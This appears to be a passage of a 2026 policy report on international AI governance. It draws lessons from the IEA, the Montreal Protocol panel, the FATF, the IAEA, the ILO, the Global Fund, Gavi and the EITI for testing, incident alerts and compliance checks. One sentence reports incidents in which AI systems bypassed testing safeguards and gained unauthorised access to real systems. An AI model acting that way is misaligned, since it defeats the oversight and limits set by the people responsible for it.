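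In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the testing and reporting but doubts that the institution is needed. He thinks too few people outside the companies can test a frontier model, and that a central body would not supply more of them. He would instead build that expertise in many countries and connect it.

His best evidence comes from internet security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. A coordination centre was set up afterwards, but it never became a world authority. Companies, universities and governments created their own response teams, and a forum called FIRST has connected them since 1990. This arrangement is a good model for alerts and has lasted for more than three decades.

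It is less convincing for the other tasks. A network operator that hears of a flaw can usually protect its own machines, so it gains from joining. But a frontier developer may lose nothing by refusing an outside test, and no other member can examine the model in its place. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and says his network would need common standards, trusted channels for sensitive information, accreditation of testing bodies and controlled access to models. Someone has to be able to refuse accreditation, so even his network needs a central body for some purposes.

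Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* for expanding existing bodies. Their co-author Andrew Wyckoff was the OECD's director for science and technology when GPAI began there. They call consolidation premature because AI changes quickly and no single body could keep up with all of it, and they see overlapping forums as natural experiments in which some fail and others do better than expected. They also expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, since wider groups have less common ground.

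They wrote in February 2025, before the incidents cited in the Call, in which AI systems bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Overlap between forums is useful for comparing policies, but in an emergency each body may assume that another has sent the warning. Their example of successful self-governance is ICANN, which manages internet domain names. It works partly because it coordinates a single central list of top-level domains, and no AI forum controls anything that developers need as much.

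Britain and Canada did not need a new organisation to plan joint work on AI evaluations and standards. In October 2026 they recommitted their AI institutes to working together, with plans to share information on frontier risks, collaborate on technical standards and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). INTAiC, a network that the Paris Peace Forum (2026) presented in July, pools evidence on the misuse of AI in cyberspace. Its contributors include Microsoft and CeSIA, so companies and their critics can work on the same evidence.

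| Task | Where it could go now | What is missing | Is a new body necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluations | NAAIMES, or pairs of national institutes | Assured access to unreleased models | No |
| Incident alerts | Existing cybersecurity channels | A severity scale, reporting deadlines and a duty desk for AI | No, but a small central desk is |
| Common standards | International standards bodies; NAAIMES for test methods | Speed, and wider participation | No |
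| Compliance checks | National regulators; the European Commission in the EU | A right to inspect across borders | Yes, once governments will grant that right |
| Convening at a threshold | No body with an agreed AI threshold | A measure, and someone with authority to declare it crossed | No, if an existing secretariat gets that authority |

A new organisation is worth creating when a task needs a legal right that no existing body holds and governments are ready to grant it. Only cross-border compliance checks need such a right, and governments are not yet ready to grant it, because the home governments of most leading developers have signed neither text.

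Alerts also need a central desk, because if each of the Declaration's 18 signatories kept a separate secure channel to every other, they would have to maintain 153 channels instead of 18. NAAIMES could host the desk, although companies are not members of that network. The OECD staff who serve GPAI could also host it, provided that members did not have to approve each warning. The host should test the desk before it is needed, for example by sending a mock warning about hospital software late on a Saturday night and counting how many health ministries have confirmed receipt by morning.

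## Study bodies where governments decide and others supply the expertise

Governments have had authority without the necessary expertise before. During the oil shortage of 1973–74, oil companies shared out the remaining supplies without direct government involvement. Four institutions now combine specialist knowledge with government power in different ways: the International Energy Agency (IEA), the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Companies and charities have no vote in any of them, whereas employers and workers do vote in the International Labour Organization.

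### The International Energy Agency

According to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s history of its first twenty years, the industrial countries were "ill-equipped, for lack of information" when the 1973 oil shortage began. The United States called an international conference in 1974, and the treaty that followed, the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, set up the IEA as an autonomous agency within the OECD. The IEA's budget is part of the OECD's, but a Governing Board of member governments controls its money and work, as the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explained in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981).

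Each member must hold emergency oil reserves. The treaty first required enough to cover 60 days of consumption without net oil imports, and it provided for the Board to raise this to 90 days. An annex specifies which oil counts. Oil in refinery tanks and barges does, but oil in pipelines, petrol stations and tankers at sea does not. Members also initially had to deduct 10 percent for oil that would be unusable even in the worst emergency.

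The treaty also gives the IEA's staff, the Secretariat, regular data from oil companies. Each government must require the companies in its jurisdiction to report on subjects such as production, stocks, costs, prices and investment, and must pass the information to the Secretariat. The routine reports exclude patents, manufacturing processes, individual sales and customer lists. A separate part of the system covers the information the Secretariat needs to run the emergency measures.

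An AI treaty could copy this arrangement. It could require each developer's home government to report serious incidents, planned training runs and test results for unreleased models, but not model parameters or training methods.

### How the IEA's emergency measures start

The treaty's emergency measures go ahead unless governments vote to stop them:

1. The Secretariat finds, after consulting oil companies, that the group's supplies have fallen or will fall by at least 7 percent of its normal consumption. It tells every member at once.
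2. A committee of senior officials meets within 48 hours to check the data, and reports to the Governing Board within another 48.
3. The Board meets within 48 hours of receiving the report.
4. The measures take effect unless the Board votes within a further 48 hours to stop or change them. Members then have 15 days to carry them out.

Governments therefore have at most eight days to stop the process. Once it starts, each member cuts its oil consumption by 7 percent, or by 10 percent if the shortage reaches 12 percent. Members then share the available oil by a formula, and a country with more than its entitlement must pass on the excess. If the Secretariat does not make a finding, any member can bring the matter to the Board, which can start the measures by majority vote.

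Each IEA member has three general votes, plus others that reflect its oil consumption. In the treaty's current table, which covers 30 of the 32 members, the United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes and Luxembourg has three. An ordinary majority needs 60 percent of the combined votes, or 114, and half of the general votes cast. The six countries with the most votes hold 97 and the other 24 hold 93, so neither group can reach a majority alone.

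Stopping the emergency measures is much harder. Opponents need 60 percent of the combined votes and 68 of the 90 general votes, which means at least 23 of the 30 countries. Eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force.

Majority voting applies mainly to duties that members accepted when they joined. The Board needs unanimity to impose a new duty. That limit probably made majority voting easier to accept. GAO found that in practice the Board decided by consensus.

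An AI partnership could use the same default for incident alerts. Its staff would declare a serious incident, and the agreed response would begin unless members voted against it. Eight days would be far too long to respond to a model that can break into hospital software, but founders could keep the default and shorten the deadlines.

### The companies' place in the IEA

The IEA's Secretariat had 126 staff when GAO examined the agency in 1981. A voluntary group of 47 oil companies, 21 of them American, provided data and helped plan for emergencies. A smaller Industry Advisory Board, drawn from those companies, advised the Secretariat and the governments. GAO judged that industry had significant influence but that the Governing Board made the final decisions. Only government representatives and the Secretariat attended the Governing Board's meetings.

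The International Energy Agency still keeps industry advisers out of some government discussions. The agenda for an emergency group meeting in Paris on 17 June 2026, set out in the Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2026), began with a closed session for member governments on stock levels, emergency data and the collective release of oil. An open session followed, with an update from the Industry Advisory Board. The agenda for a joint meeting on the oil market the next day included the US industry's response to the crisis and a traders' perspective.

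Having companies advise while governments decide is a better model for an AI partnership than giving companies a seat on the main council. Developers can explain what a test result means or why a proposed deadline is unworkable, then leave before governments discuss what to do about a particular company.

### The antitrust defence

Oil companies that share data on their stocks and agree where to send oil in a shortage can look like a cartel. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) explains that helping the International Energy Agency could expose companies to antitrust and breach-of-contract claims under US law. Congress therefore created a limited defence against such claims in 1975.

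The conditions, set out in U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements*, are strict:

- The Attorney General must approve the companies' agreement after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, and can amend or revoke it at any time.
- A full-time federal employee must attend every meeting, and the companies must keep a full record.
- A company that carries out a plan must prove that the approved plan specified its actions or reasonably contemplated them.
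- The defence fails if the company acted in order to injure competition, although its accuser has to prove that purpose.

The law relaxes some of its other rules for IEA bodies, whose meetings do not have to be open to the public or chaired by a federal official.

The defence originally covered only the treaty's oil-sharing system and its data reporting. In 1984 the IEA adopted a different response, in which governments release stocks together, but Congress did not extend the defence to that work until 1998. So when the IEA prepared a plan to put 2.5 million barrels a day on the market during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, it could not consult US companies on preparing it.

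GAO also found in 1981 that foreign governments and oil companies resented the reach of US antitrust law into an international agency, although the US Justice Department disputed this. GAO still preferred the monitored system to letting companies divide up the oil alone. It noted that the system let the US government observe the industry during an emergency.

AI developers that warn each other about dangerous models may need similar protection. The oil case suggests that legislators should make any defence depend on written plans and official monitoring, and review its scope whenever the partnership takes on a new task.

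### The oil release of 2026

War broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 and cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their previous level. The IEA's Executive Director called an extraordinary meeting of member governments on 10 March. The next day, all 32 members agreed to make 400 million barrels available (IEA, 2026). This was more than twice the 183 million barrels that members released in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves* (2026).

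Soon afterwards, IEA (2026) published a country-by-country list of members' promises, which totalled 426 million barrels. About 280 million would come from public stocks, 119 million from stocks that companies are legally required to hold, and 28 million from extra production. The United States promised 172 million barrels, or 40 percent of the total, and Japan almost 80 million. Britain, Italy and Spain planned to rely entirely on company stocks, so industry there would supply the oil as well as the expertise.

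Delivering the oil took much longer than deciding to release it. On 7 October, with diesel prices at a record high, the members agreed to speed up the release and put diesel first, according to *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026). By 15 October, seven months after the original decision, members had released about 330 million barrels and still had 100 million to release, according to *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (Xinhua, 2026).

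The Strait of Hormuz carried 20 million barrels a day in 2025, so 330 million barrels replaced only about sixteen days of normal traffic. The IEA called the release a buffer and said that the return of regular shipping mattered more. The case is good evidence that governments with prepared reserves and shared data can agree quickly, but weaker evidence that a central body can make them deliver quickly, since each member released its oil on a timetable suited to its own circumstances.

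### The oil crisis that missed the threshold

The IEA's worst early failure came in 1979, when the Iranian revolution disrupted oil supplies. World oil prices rose by 160 percent, but the emergency system did not start because the shortage never reached 7 percent. Members tried to cut expected consumption by 5 percent, but GAO concluded that this failed to prevent the crisis.

The founders had based the threshold on lost oil supply, but much of the damage came through prices. After war began between Iraq and Iran in 1980, members adopted an informal sharing system and more flexible rules for using oil stocks, which let them act before a shortage reached 7 percent. The formal sharing system had never been activated when the Department of Energy described it in 1998.

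The founders of an AI partnership could make the same mistake with capability thresholds. A rule triggered only when a single model can break into a hospital network without help would miss a group of weaker models that criminals combine to do the same thing. A threshold usefully guarantees that governments will meet, but staff should also be able to convene them when a danger does not fit the definition.

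### The Montreal Protocol's technology panel

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 6 requires governments to review those limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on which uses of a chemical have workable alternatives, how soon industry could adopt them and at what cost.

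The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has about 20 members and draws on committees that cover particular uses of the chemicals the treaty controls, such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression. Governments nominate the experts, many of whom work for or advise companies that make or use the chemicals. The experts serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. They supply technical information to governments, which decide the policy.

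That advice can lead to binding law without a new treaty. Under Article 2, governments may "adjust" the limits on a chemical that the Protocol already controls. They seek consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after the official notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

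Governments used this procedure to tighten the limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main refrigerants and aerosol gases of the time. In 1987 industrialised countries agreed to halve their consumption by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Edward Parson's history of the negotiations, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), attributes much of this rapid tightening to the technology assessments.

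The experts could also tell governments when an industry was asking for more than it needed. Several governments asked for permission to keep producing halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, after the 1994 phase-out. The panel advised that existing and recycled supplies would be enough, and governments granted no exemptions for that year.

Companies had reasons to help. Electronics and refrigerator makers needed to know which alternatives worked, and chemical producers hoped to sell the substitutes. A frontier AI developer may have nothing to sell if governments decide that a costly safeguard is feasible. An AI panel should therefore recruit from security companies, rival developers and firms that use models, as well as from the company whose practice is in question.

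TEAP could not detect cheating by itself. Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, after the worldwide phase-out in 2010. But *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found from air samples that emissions had risen by about 25 percent since 2012. Other scientists traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery, and by then Chinese authorities had increased enforcement.

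An AI partnership could copy the adjustment procedure. Governments would put test methods and safety thresholds in an annex, ask a technical panel to review them every few months, and agree in advance that a qualified majority could tighten them. But the panel would need evidence other than companies' declarations, because independent laboratories can't detect unreleased models the way they can detect CFC-11 in the air.

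### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty, and its mandate creates no legal rights or obligations. It sets standards, known as the 40 Recommendations, and checks whether countries follow them. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards, most of them through regional bodies rather than as FATF members.

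The FATF gets most of its expertise from its members. The assessors for each peer review come from other countries' finance ministries, police forces, regulators and financial intelligence units, with support from the secretariat. They study the laws of the country under review, visit for about two weeks, and interview officials, banks and others. They grade the laws and the results of those laws separately, so a country that passes a good law but doesn't apply it should still do badly. The members then debate the report and publish it.

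A country with serious weaknesses usually gets a year to improve. If it doesn't improve, the FATF may agree an action plan with it and put it on a public "grey list" until it completes the plan. In the most serious cases, such as North Korea, the FATF calls on all countries to take protective measures.

Grey-listing can be expensive for a country, even though it doesn't compel anyone to act, because banks and investors treat a listed country as a riskier place to do business. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. Pakistan was on the list from June 2018 to October 2022 and had to complete 34 action items to leave it.

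The same pressure also led countries to adopt a bad standard. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, the FATF declared that non-profit organisations were "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, and told countries to make sure nobody could misuse them. Some governments used the standard to justify tighter control of charities and campaign groups. Banks delayed transfers or closed accounts, because a small charity working in a war zone earned them little and could expose them to a large fine. In a survey by the Charity & Security Network, *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with banking.

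After sustained pressure from non-profits, the FATF removed its claim in 2016 that they were particularly vulnerable, and told governments to concentrate on organisations at real risk. But the misuse continued. In 2020 Türkiye passed a law against the financing of weapons of mass destruction that also let its interior ministry suspend NGO officials whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences. The FATF revised the standard again in 2023 and warned explicitly against measures that disrupt legitimate charitable work.

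Governments could use the FATF's approach to check compliance on AI without waiting for a treaty. They could send testers and regulators to review each other's oversight of developers, and publish the grades. Listing poorly rated countries would work only if somebody acted on the list, for example if governments refused to buy models from companies in those countries. The non-profit case is a reason to ask who else a standard will affect before adopting it. A rule that treats all open-weight models as dangerous could do similar damage to university researchers who pose little risk.

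### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has far more technical capacity of its own than the other three institutions. It employs inspectors and runs laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. It can also send samples to approved national laboratories for a second analysis. Its Statute gives inspectors access to the places, data and people they need to check nuclear material under safeguards, although agreements with each state set the terms.

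Inspectors check a state's declaration by weighing items, taking samples for laboratory analysis, reading records, and installing seals and cameras. They report any breach they find to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

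North Korea tested this process soon after it let inspectors in. In 1992 it declared having separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have hidden some. The agency asked to inspect two more sites in February 1993, and North Korea refused. On 1 April the Board found it in breach and referred it to the Security Council by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions.

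The technical work succeeded, but the authority behind it was weak. The Security Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The IAEA's major failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme, run partly at a site they were visiting. Their job was mainly to confirm declarations, and they had little practical ability to search for anything else. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but it applies only to states that separately accept it.

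An AI partnership that plans to check compliance should learn from both cases. It needs its own testers and computing power to verify what a company says about an unreleased model. The testers also need the right to ask about models that the company has not declared. The founders should agree on what happens after a bad finding, since referring it to divided governments may achieve nothing.

### The four compared

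| Institution | Technical capacity | Authority it feeds | Episode | Failure | What an AI partnership could copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | Company data, industry advisers and a permanent staff | Binding Board decisions; national oil stocks | 400 million barrels agreed within a day of an emergency meeting in 2026 | Prices rose 160 percent in 1979 without reaching the 7 percent threshold | Data duties through home governments; responses that start unless members stop them; a monitored antitrust defence |
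| TEAP | Experts from industry, government and universities | Binding adjustments to chemical limits | End date for CFCs moved from 2000 to 1996 | Missed illicit CFC-11 production | Technical annexes that governments can tighten without a new treaty |
| FATF | Officials from other countries | National laws; pressure from banks and investors | Pakistan completed 34 action items to leave the grey list | Its standard on non-profits harmed legitimate charities | Peer review with published grades |
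| IAEA | Its own inspectors and laboratories | Board findings; referral to the Security Council | Samples contradicted North Korea's declaration of 90 grams of plutonium | Missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991 | Independent testers with a right to look beyond declarations |

The IEA and TEAP are the best models for AI where companies and governments both gain from sharing information, such as alerts and test methods. The FATF and the IAEA are more relevant when a government or company has a reason to hide something.

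### Where the analogies break down

Oil, chemicals and fissile material are easier to measure than AI capability. A barrel of oil released in Japan is much like one released in Texas, and the IAEA can work with fixed quantities, such as the eight kilograms of plutonium it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Even these measurements cause disputes. GAO, for example, called the IEA's 90-day reserve figure misleading. A model's measured ability can change when a tester writes better instructions, connects it to other software or gives it more time, so two honest laboratories may reach different results with the same model.

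In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the comparison between AI and nuclear technology is better than it looks, because governments can count the chips that developers need for training. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Belfield proposes an international AI agency that would grow out of the network of national testing institutes and eventually audit data centres. Countries that refused to take part would lose access to advanced chips.

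This is a good argument for monitoring chips, which could help an agency find large undeclared training runs. But the number of chips only shows what a developer could train, so a partnership would still have to test what the finished models can do. Belfield describes computing power as a proxy for capability and acknowledges that the proposals would be less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites.

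It would also have nothing like an oil reserve. IEA members can release stored oil during a shortage, but when a dangerous AI model spreads, governments have to rely on other responses they have prepared in advance, such as software repairs, emergency contacts and agreements with cloud companies to cut off a customer.

The most serious difference is political, because the strongest AI companies are based in very few countries, mainly the United States and China. When GAO studied the IEA, 26 of the 47 participating oil companies were based outside the United States, so the IEA could still have obtained useful data if American firms had left. An AI partnership without the United States would have little legal power over most of the leading developers beyond the conditions its members set for sales in their own markets.

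The nuclear system dealt with a similar concentration of power by treating states unequally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI agency on the same terms would mainly inspect the countries with the least AI development. It would instead have to begin with the states that host the leading developers, and those states have the most reason to refuse.

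Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and concludes that the comparison can still be useful despite the differences between nuclear technology and AI, because a nuclear policy that would fail for AI also offers a lesson. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international organisation. The Soviet Union rejected it, and some scholars in Hatz's review conclude that Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan that lets today's leading AI states keep their advantage while inspecting everyone else would probably meet the same objection.

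Concentration also affects who should belong. The IEA admits only OECD members, so its share of the market shrank as demand surged in emerging economies after 2000. In *The International Energy Agency's Hybrid Model*, Patrick treats this change as a test of whether old institutions can adapt. The IEA now invites "association countries" to some meetings, but not to the closed session on stocks. An AI partnership that copied the OECD's membership would exclude China from the start, along with many of the countries that need the partnership's warnings.

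## Study bodies where companies, workers or civil society vote

Oil companies advise the International Energy Agency, but governments make the decisions. Four other bodies give people outside government a vote: the International Labour Organization (ILO), the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the vaccine alliance Gavi, and the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which covers payments for oil, gas and minerals. Observers can speak without having a vote, as companies and civil society groups do in GPAI's Plenary, so a vote is worth giving only if it achieves something that speaking alone does not.

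### The International Labour Organization

Each of the ILO's 187 member states sends four delegates to the annual Conference. Under the ILO constitution, in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag 1* (2015), two represent the government, one represents the country's employers and one represents its workers. Delegates vote individually, so a country's worker delegate can vote against its government.

Governments nominate all four delegates, but the ILO constitution requires them to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the most representative employers' and workers' organisations, where these exist. The Conference can refuse to seat a delegate chosen in breach of this rule. These organisations may also suggest subjects for the Conference, although the Governing Body settles the agenda. Half of that body's 56 members represent governments, a quarter employers and a quarter workers.

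A new convention, the ILO's form of treaty, needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every state sent a full delegation and everyone voted, there would be 748 votes and a convention would need 499. Governments would have 374 votes, too few to adopt a convention alone. Employers would have 187 and would need another 63 to block one.

The convention on violence and harassment at work went through these steps:

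1. In November 2015 the Governing Body put the subject on the agenda for 2018.
2. The Conference discussed it in June 2018 and again a year later. On 21 June 2019 delegates adopted the convention by 439 votes to 7, with 30 abstentions.
3. The session closed that day, which gave every member state a year to bring the convention before whichever authority could legislate on it, usually parliament. The ILO constitution allows up to 18 months in exceptional circumstances, so the final deadline was 21 December 2020.
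4. Each government had to tell the ILO which authority it had approached and what that authority had done.
5. Where the authority consented, the state ratified the convention and became bound by it. Other states only had to report from time to time on their own law and practice.

The duty in step 3 applies even to a state whose delegates all voted no. If a government ignores it, Article 30 of the ILO constitution lets any other member refer the failure to the Governing Body. An AI partnership could borrow this duty for test standards. Each government would have to put an agreed standard before its regulator within a year, and the regulator could still reject it.

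Employers and workers can use their votes to make governments seek support from outside their ranks. At full attendance, even if all the governments agree, they need votes from a third of the other delegates. As observers, employers and workers could have argued for the same wording, but governments could have ignored them.

The process is slow. This convention took more than three and a half years to get from the agenda to adoption. Giving interest groups a formal share in the work also lets them stall it. In 2012 the employers' group disputed the ILO legal experts' conclusion that the convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike. Employers and workers then could not agree on a list of cases for the Conference committee that examines breaches of conventions, so the committee examined no individual cases that year. The dispute over the right to strike was still open in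 November 2023, when the Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion.

### The Global Fund's two blocs

The Global Fund pays for programmes against three diseases in poorer countries. Its bylaws divide the board's 20 voting seats equally between two blocs (The Global Fund, 2022). The donor bloc has eight seats for donor governments, one for companies and one for private foundations. The implementer bloc has seven seats for developing countries, two for NGOs and one for people living with the diseases.

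Most seats belong to a constituency, a group that shares the seat and chooses who fills it. The Global Fund's *Constituencies* lists Canada, Switzerland and Australia under one seat and Germany under its own.

The board tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, any voting member may call a vote, and a motion needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each bloc.

Suppose all 20 board members vote on a plan to cut grants to middle-income countries. All ten members of the donor bloc and six of the seven developing countries vote for it. The two NGOs, the communities' representative and the other developing country vote against it. The plan has 16 votes but fails, because it needs seven from the implementer bloc and has only six. If two of the four opponents had been in each bloc, the plan would have passed with eight votes in each.

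Attendance affects the result, because the board can do business with six members of each bloc present, as long as the chair or vice-chair also attends.

| Members present in a bloc | Votes needed | Votes that block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

When eight or fewer implementers attend, the two NGOs and the communities' representative can therefore block a motion by themselves. The company and foundation seats can never do this, because there are only two of them. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the bylaws count everyone present.

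At a full meeting, votes from outside government matter only when governments disagree. Seven developing countries can carry their bloc without the NGOs, and eight donors can carry theirs without the company. But to stop something, the NGOs and communities need to persuade only one government. If they were observers, three of the bloc's seven governments would have to object.

The bylaws also provide a faster procedure, in which the board circulates a motion that passes unless four members of one bloc object. A motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each bloc object, so a bloc can use this procedure to stop a grant on its own but needs help from the other bloc to stop a refusal.

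Two-bloc voting is harder to explain than a simple majority. The founding framework of GCERF, a fund that supports community projects against violent extremism, called for two similar blocs. But according to GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), its secretariat proposed instead a simple majority of the voting members present, "for the sake of simplicity". The drawback is that the side with more seats can then outvote the other.

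### Vaccine makers on Gavi's board

Gavi pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the UN children's agency, UNICEF, buys most of them on its behalf. Vaccine manufacturers have sat on Gavi's board since its first meeting in 1999. Under the statutes, last amended in June 2018 (Gavi, 2018), they have two seats, one for manufacturers in industrialised countries and one for those in developing countries. Governments have ten seats. UNICEF, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Bank, the Gates Foundation, civil society and research institutes have one each. Nine independent members bring the total to 27 votes.

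The manufacturers have a direct interest in what the board decides. Under the procedures of the developing-country manufacturers' network (DCVMN 2014), companies that supply Gavi or hope to can join the constituency, so an interest in Gavi's purchases is almost a requirement for the seat.

According to *The role of global health partnerships in vaccine equity*, Jean Stéphenne, a former president of the vaccine maker SmithKline Biologicals, presented the industry's terms at Gavi's first partners' meeting in 2000. They included "reasonable prices" and a ban on compulsory licensing, in which a government lets other firms copy a patented product.

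The arrangement drew strong criticism in 2011, when the Dutch company Crucell joined the board. Nearly 60 percent of Crucell's revenue the previous year came from selling one vaccine to Gavi, according to KFF's *Appointment of Drug Company to GAVI Board Draws Criticism From NGOs*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Oxfam (2011) called on Gavi to end the conflict of interest. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières accepted that Gavi had to work closely with drug companies, but its Access Campaign objected to giving them voting power.

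Gavi replied that it kept members with a direct conflict out of the discussion and did not give them the documents. It also pointed out that every board member had conflicts, including UNICEF, which handles nearly all the purchases.

#### How Gavi handles conflicts of interest

*The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* (Klabbers, 2025) describes how Gavi changed its conflict-of-interest rules for vaccine manufacturers on its board. Until 2009 a separate board of independent individuals made the funding decisions, so the manufacturers rarely faced a conflict. That board then merged with the one on which the manufacturers sat. In 2011 Gavi sent the manufacturers out of the room before the board discussed paying for new types of vaccine. They objected that they could have told the board how long production would take, and that other members also stood to gain or lose. Later, Gavi let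 them stay, make a statement and answer questions, but not vote. It gradually applied the same rule to every organisation that might receive money from a decision.

Gavi's *Conflicts of Interest Policy for Governance Bodies* (2020) adds duties of disclosure:

- Members must declare their own and their relatives' interests when they join, every year after that, and whenever a new interest arises.
- The policy covers perceived and potential conflicts as well as actual ones.
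- The secretariat keeps a register and presents the relevant declarations at each meeting.
- A member who moves between two organisations with seats on the board still counts as connected to the old one for 12 months.
- Governments that receive vaccines may vote on general policy, but not on programmes specific to their own country.
- A serious breach can lead to removal from the board.

Gavi also keeps manufacturers out of its most sensitive decisions. Manufacturers gave up their seat on the Executive Committee in 2012, according to a Gavi statement reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012). Only the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee can now take decisions on the board's behalf, under Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020). It handles commercially sensitive matters, and Gavi's *Market-Sensitive Decisions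 Committee Charter* (2023) gives manufacturers no seat on it.

The December 2025 board meeting shows how the rules work in practice. Gavi's *Declarations of Interest* (2025) identifies the industry's representatives as Joan Benson of Merck and Sai Prasad of the Indian company Bharat Biotech. According to Gavi's minutes (2025), industry representatives spoke about rising costs and asked Gavi to consult them on what to do if suppliers left the market. But Benson and Prasad recused themselves from all or part of four decisions.

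One of those decisions allowed Gavi to offer vaccines that protect against more types of human papillomavirus, the main cause of cervical cancer. Merck makes the leading vaccine of this kind. Several board members wanted to drop the condition that a second manufacturer first submit its product for WHO review, because it could delay the vaccine. The board kept the condition, but the secretariat promised to look at it again.

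Recusal also affected members other than companies. When the board chose which vaccines to guarantee, seven members did not vote: the two manufacturers, UNICEF, WHO, the World Bank, and the representatives of civil society and the research institutes. That left governments, the Gates Foundation and the independent members to decide. A recusal rule aimed at companies can therefore also prevent civil society from voting if NGOs depend on the partnership for money.

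The minutes contain mistakes. They list Prasad both as absent and as recused. The papillomavirus decision is headed "Decision 13", the number already used for aid to Ukraine, but it is Decision Fourteen in the note on recusals. These may be clerical errors, but published minutes are one of the few ways outsiders can check that a member with a conflict of interest did not vote.

#### What the evidence says about Gavi's rules

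MOPAN, a network through which governments assess international organisations, considers Gavi fit for purpose overall and good value for money. But MOPAN (2024) concluded that Gavi needed to define responsibilities for risk, accountability and governance more clearly, because its duties to different partners sometimes diverge. It described these problems as minor. These are general judgements about governance, so they do not show whether the manufacturers' seats affect what Gavi buys.

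Prices provide some evidence. *Shaping markets to benefit global health* examines a vaccine against five diseases and reports that the vaccine-related cost per child fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. Klabbers describes a 2013 agreement under which an Indian manufacturer charged $1.19 a dose, compared with an average price of $2.17 the year before.

According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute, Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières wanted Gavi to publish its prices, use competition to lower them and remove companies from its board. UNICEF agreed to publish prices, and Gavi did more to encourage competition. Prices fell even though the companies kept their seats. This suggests that published prices and competition mattered more than who sat on the board, although prices might have fallen sooner without the manufacturers there.

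Gavi has continued to tighten its rules. In December 2025 the board approved a new code of ethics with penalties for breaches, and Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2025) describes plans for an external evaluation of the board in early 2026. However, Gavi's *Governance Committee Charter* still reserves a seat for the vaccine industry on the Governance Committee, which reviews the conflict-of-interest policy each year. The full board must approve any change to the policy, but an AI partnership would do better to keep companies off the equivalent committee.

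Gavi's manufacturers can therefore speak but not vote on the questions they know most about, much like observers. They can vote on other matters, such as general budgets and the choice of chief executive. For this modest gain, Gavi has had to maintain a register, a recusal procedure and a separate committee whose minutes are confidential.

### The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative

Countries that join the EITI publish what their governments receive from oil, gas and mining companies, and the companies publish what they pay. In each country, a group of officials, companies and civil society organisations oversees the work.

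The international board has a chair and 19 other members: eight from countries, six from companies and investors, and five from civil society. If the board can't reach consensus, a proposal needs 13 votes, including at least a third of the members from each of the three groups. Four of the five civil society members can therefore stop a proposal that every country and company supports.

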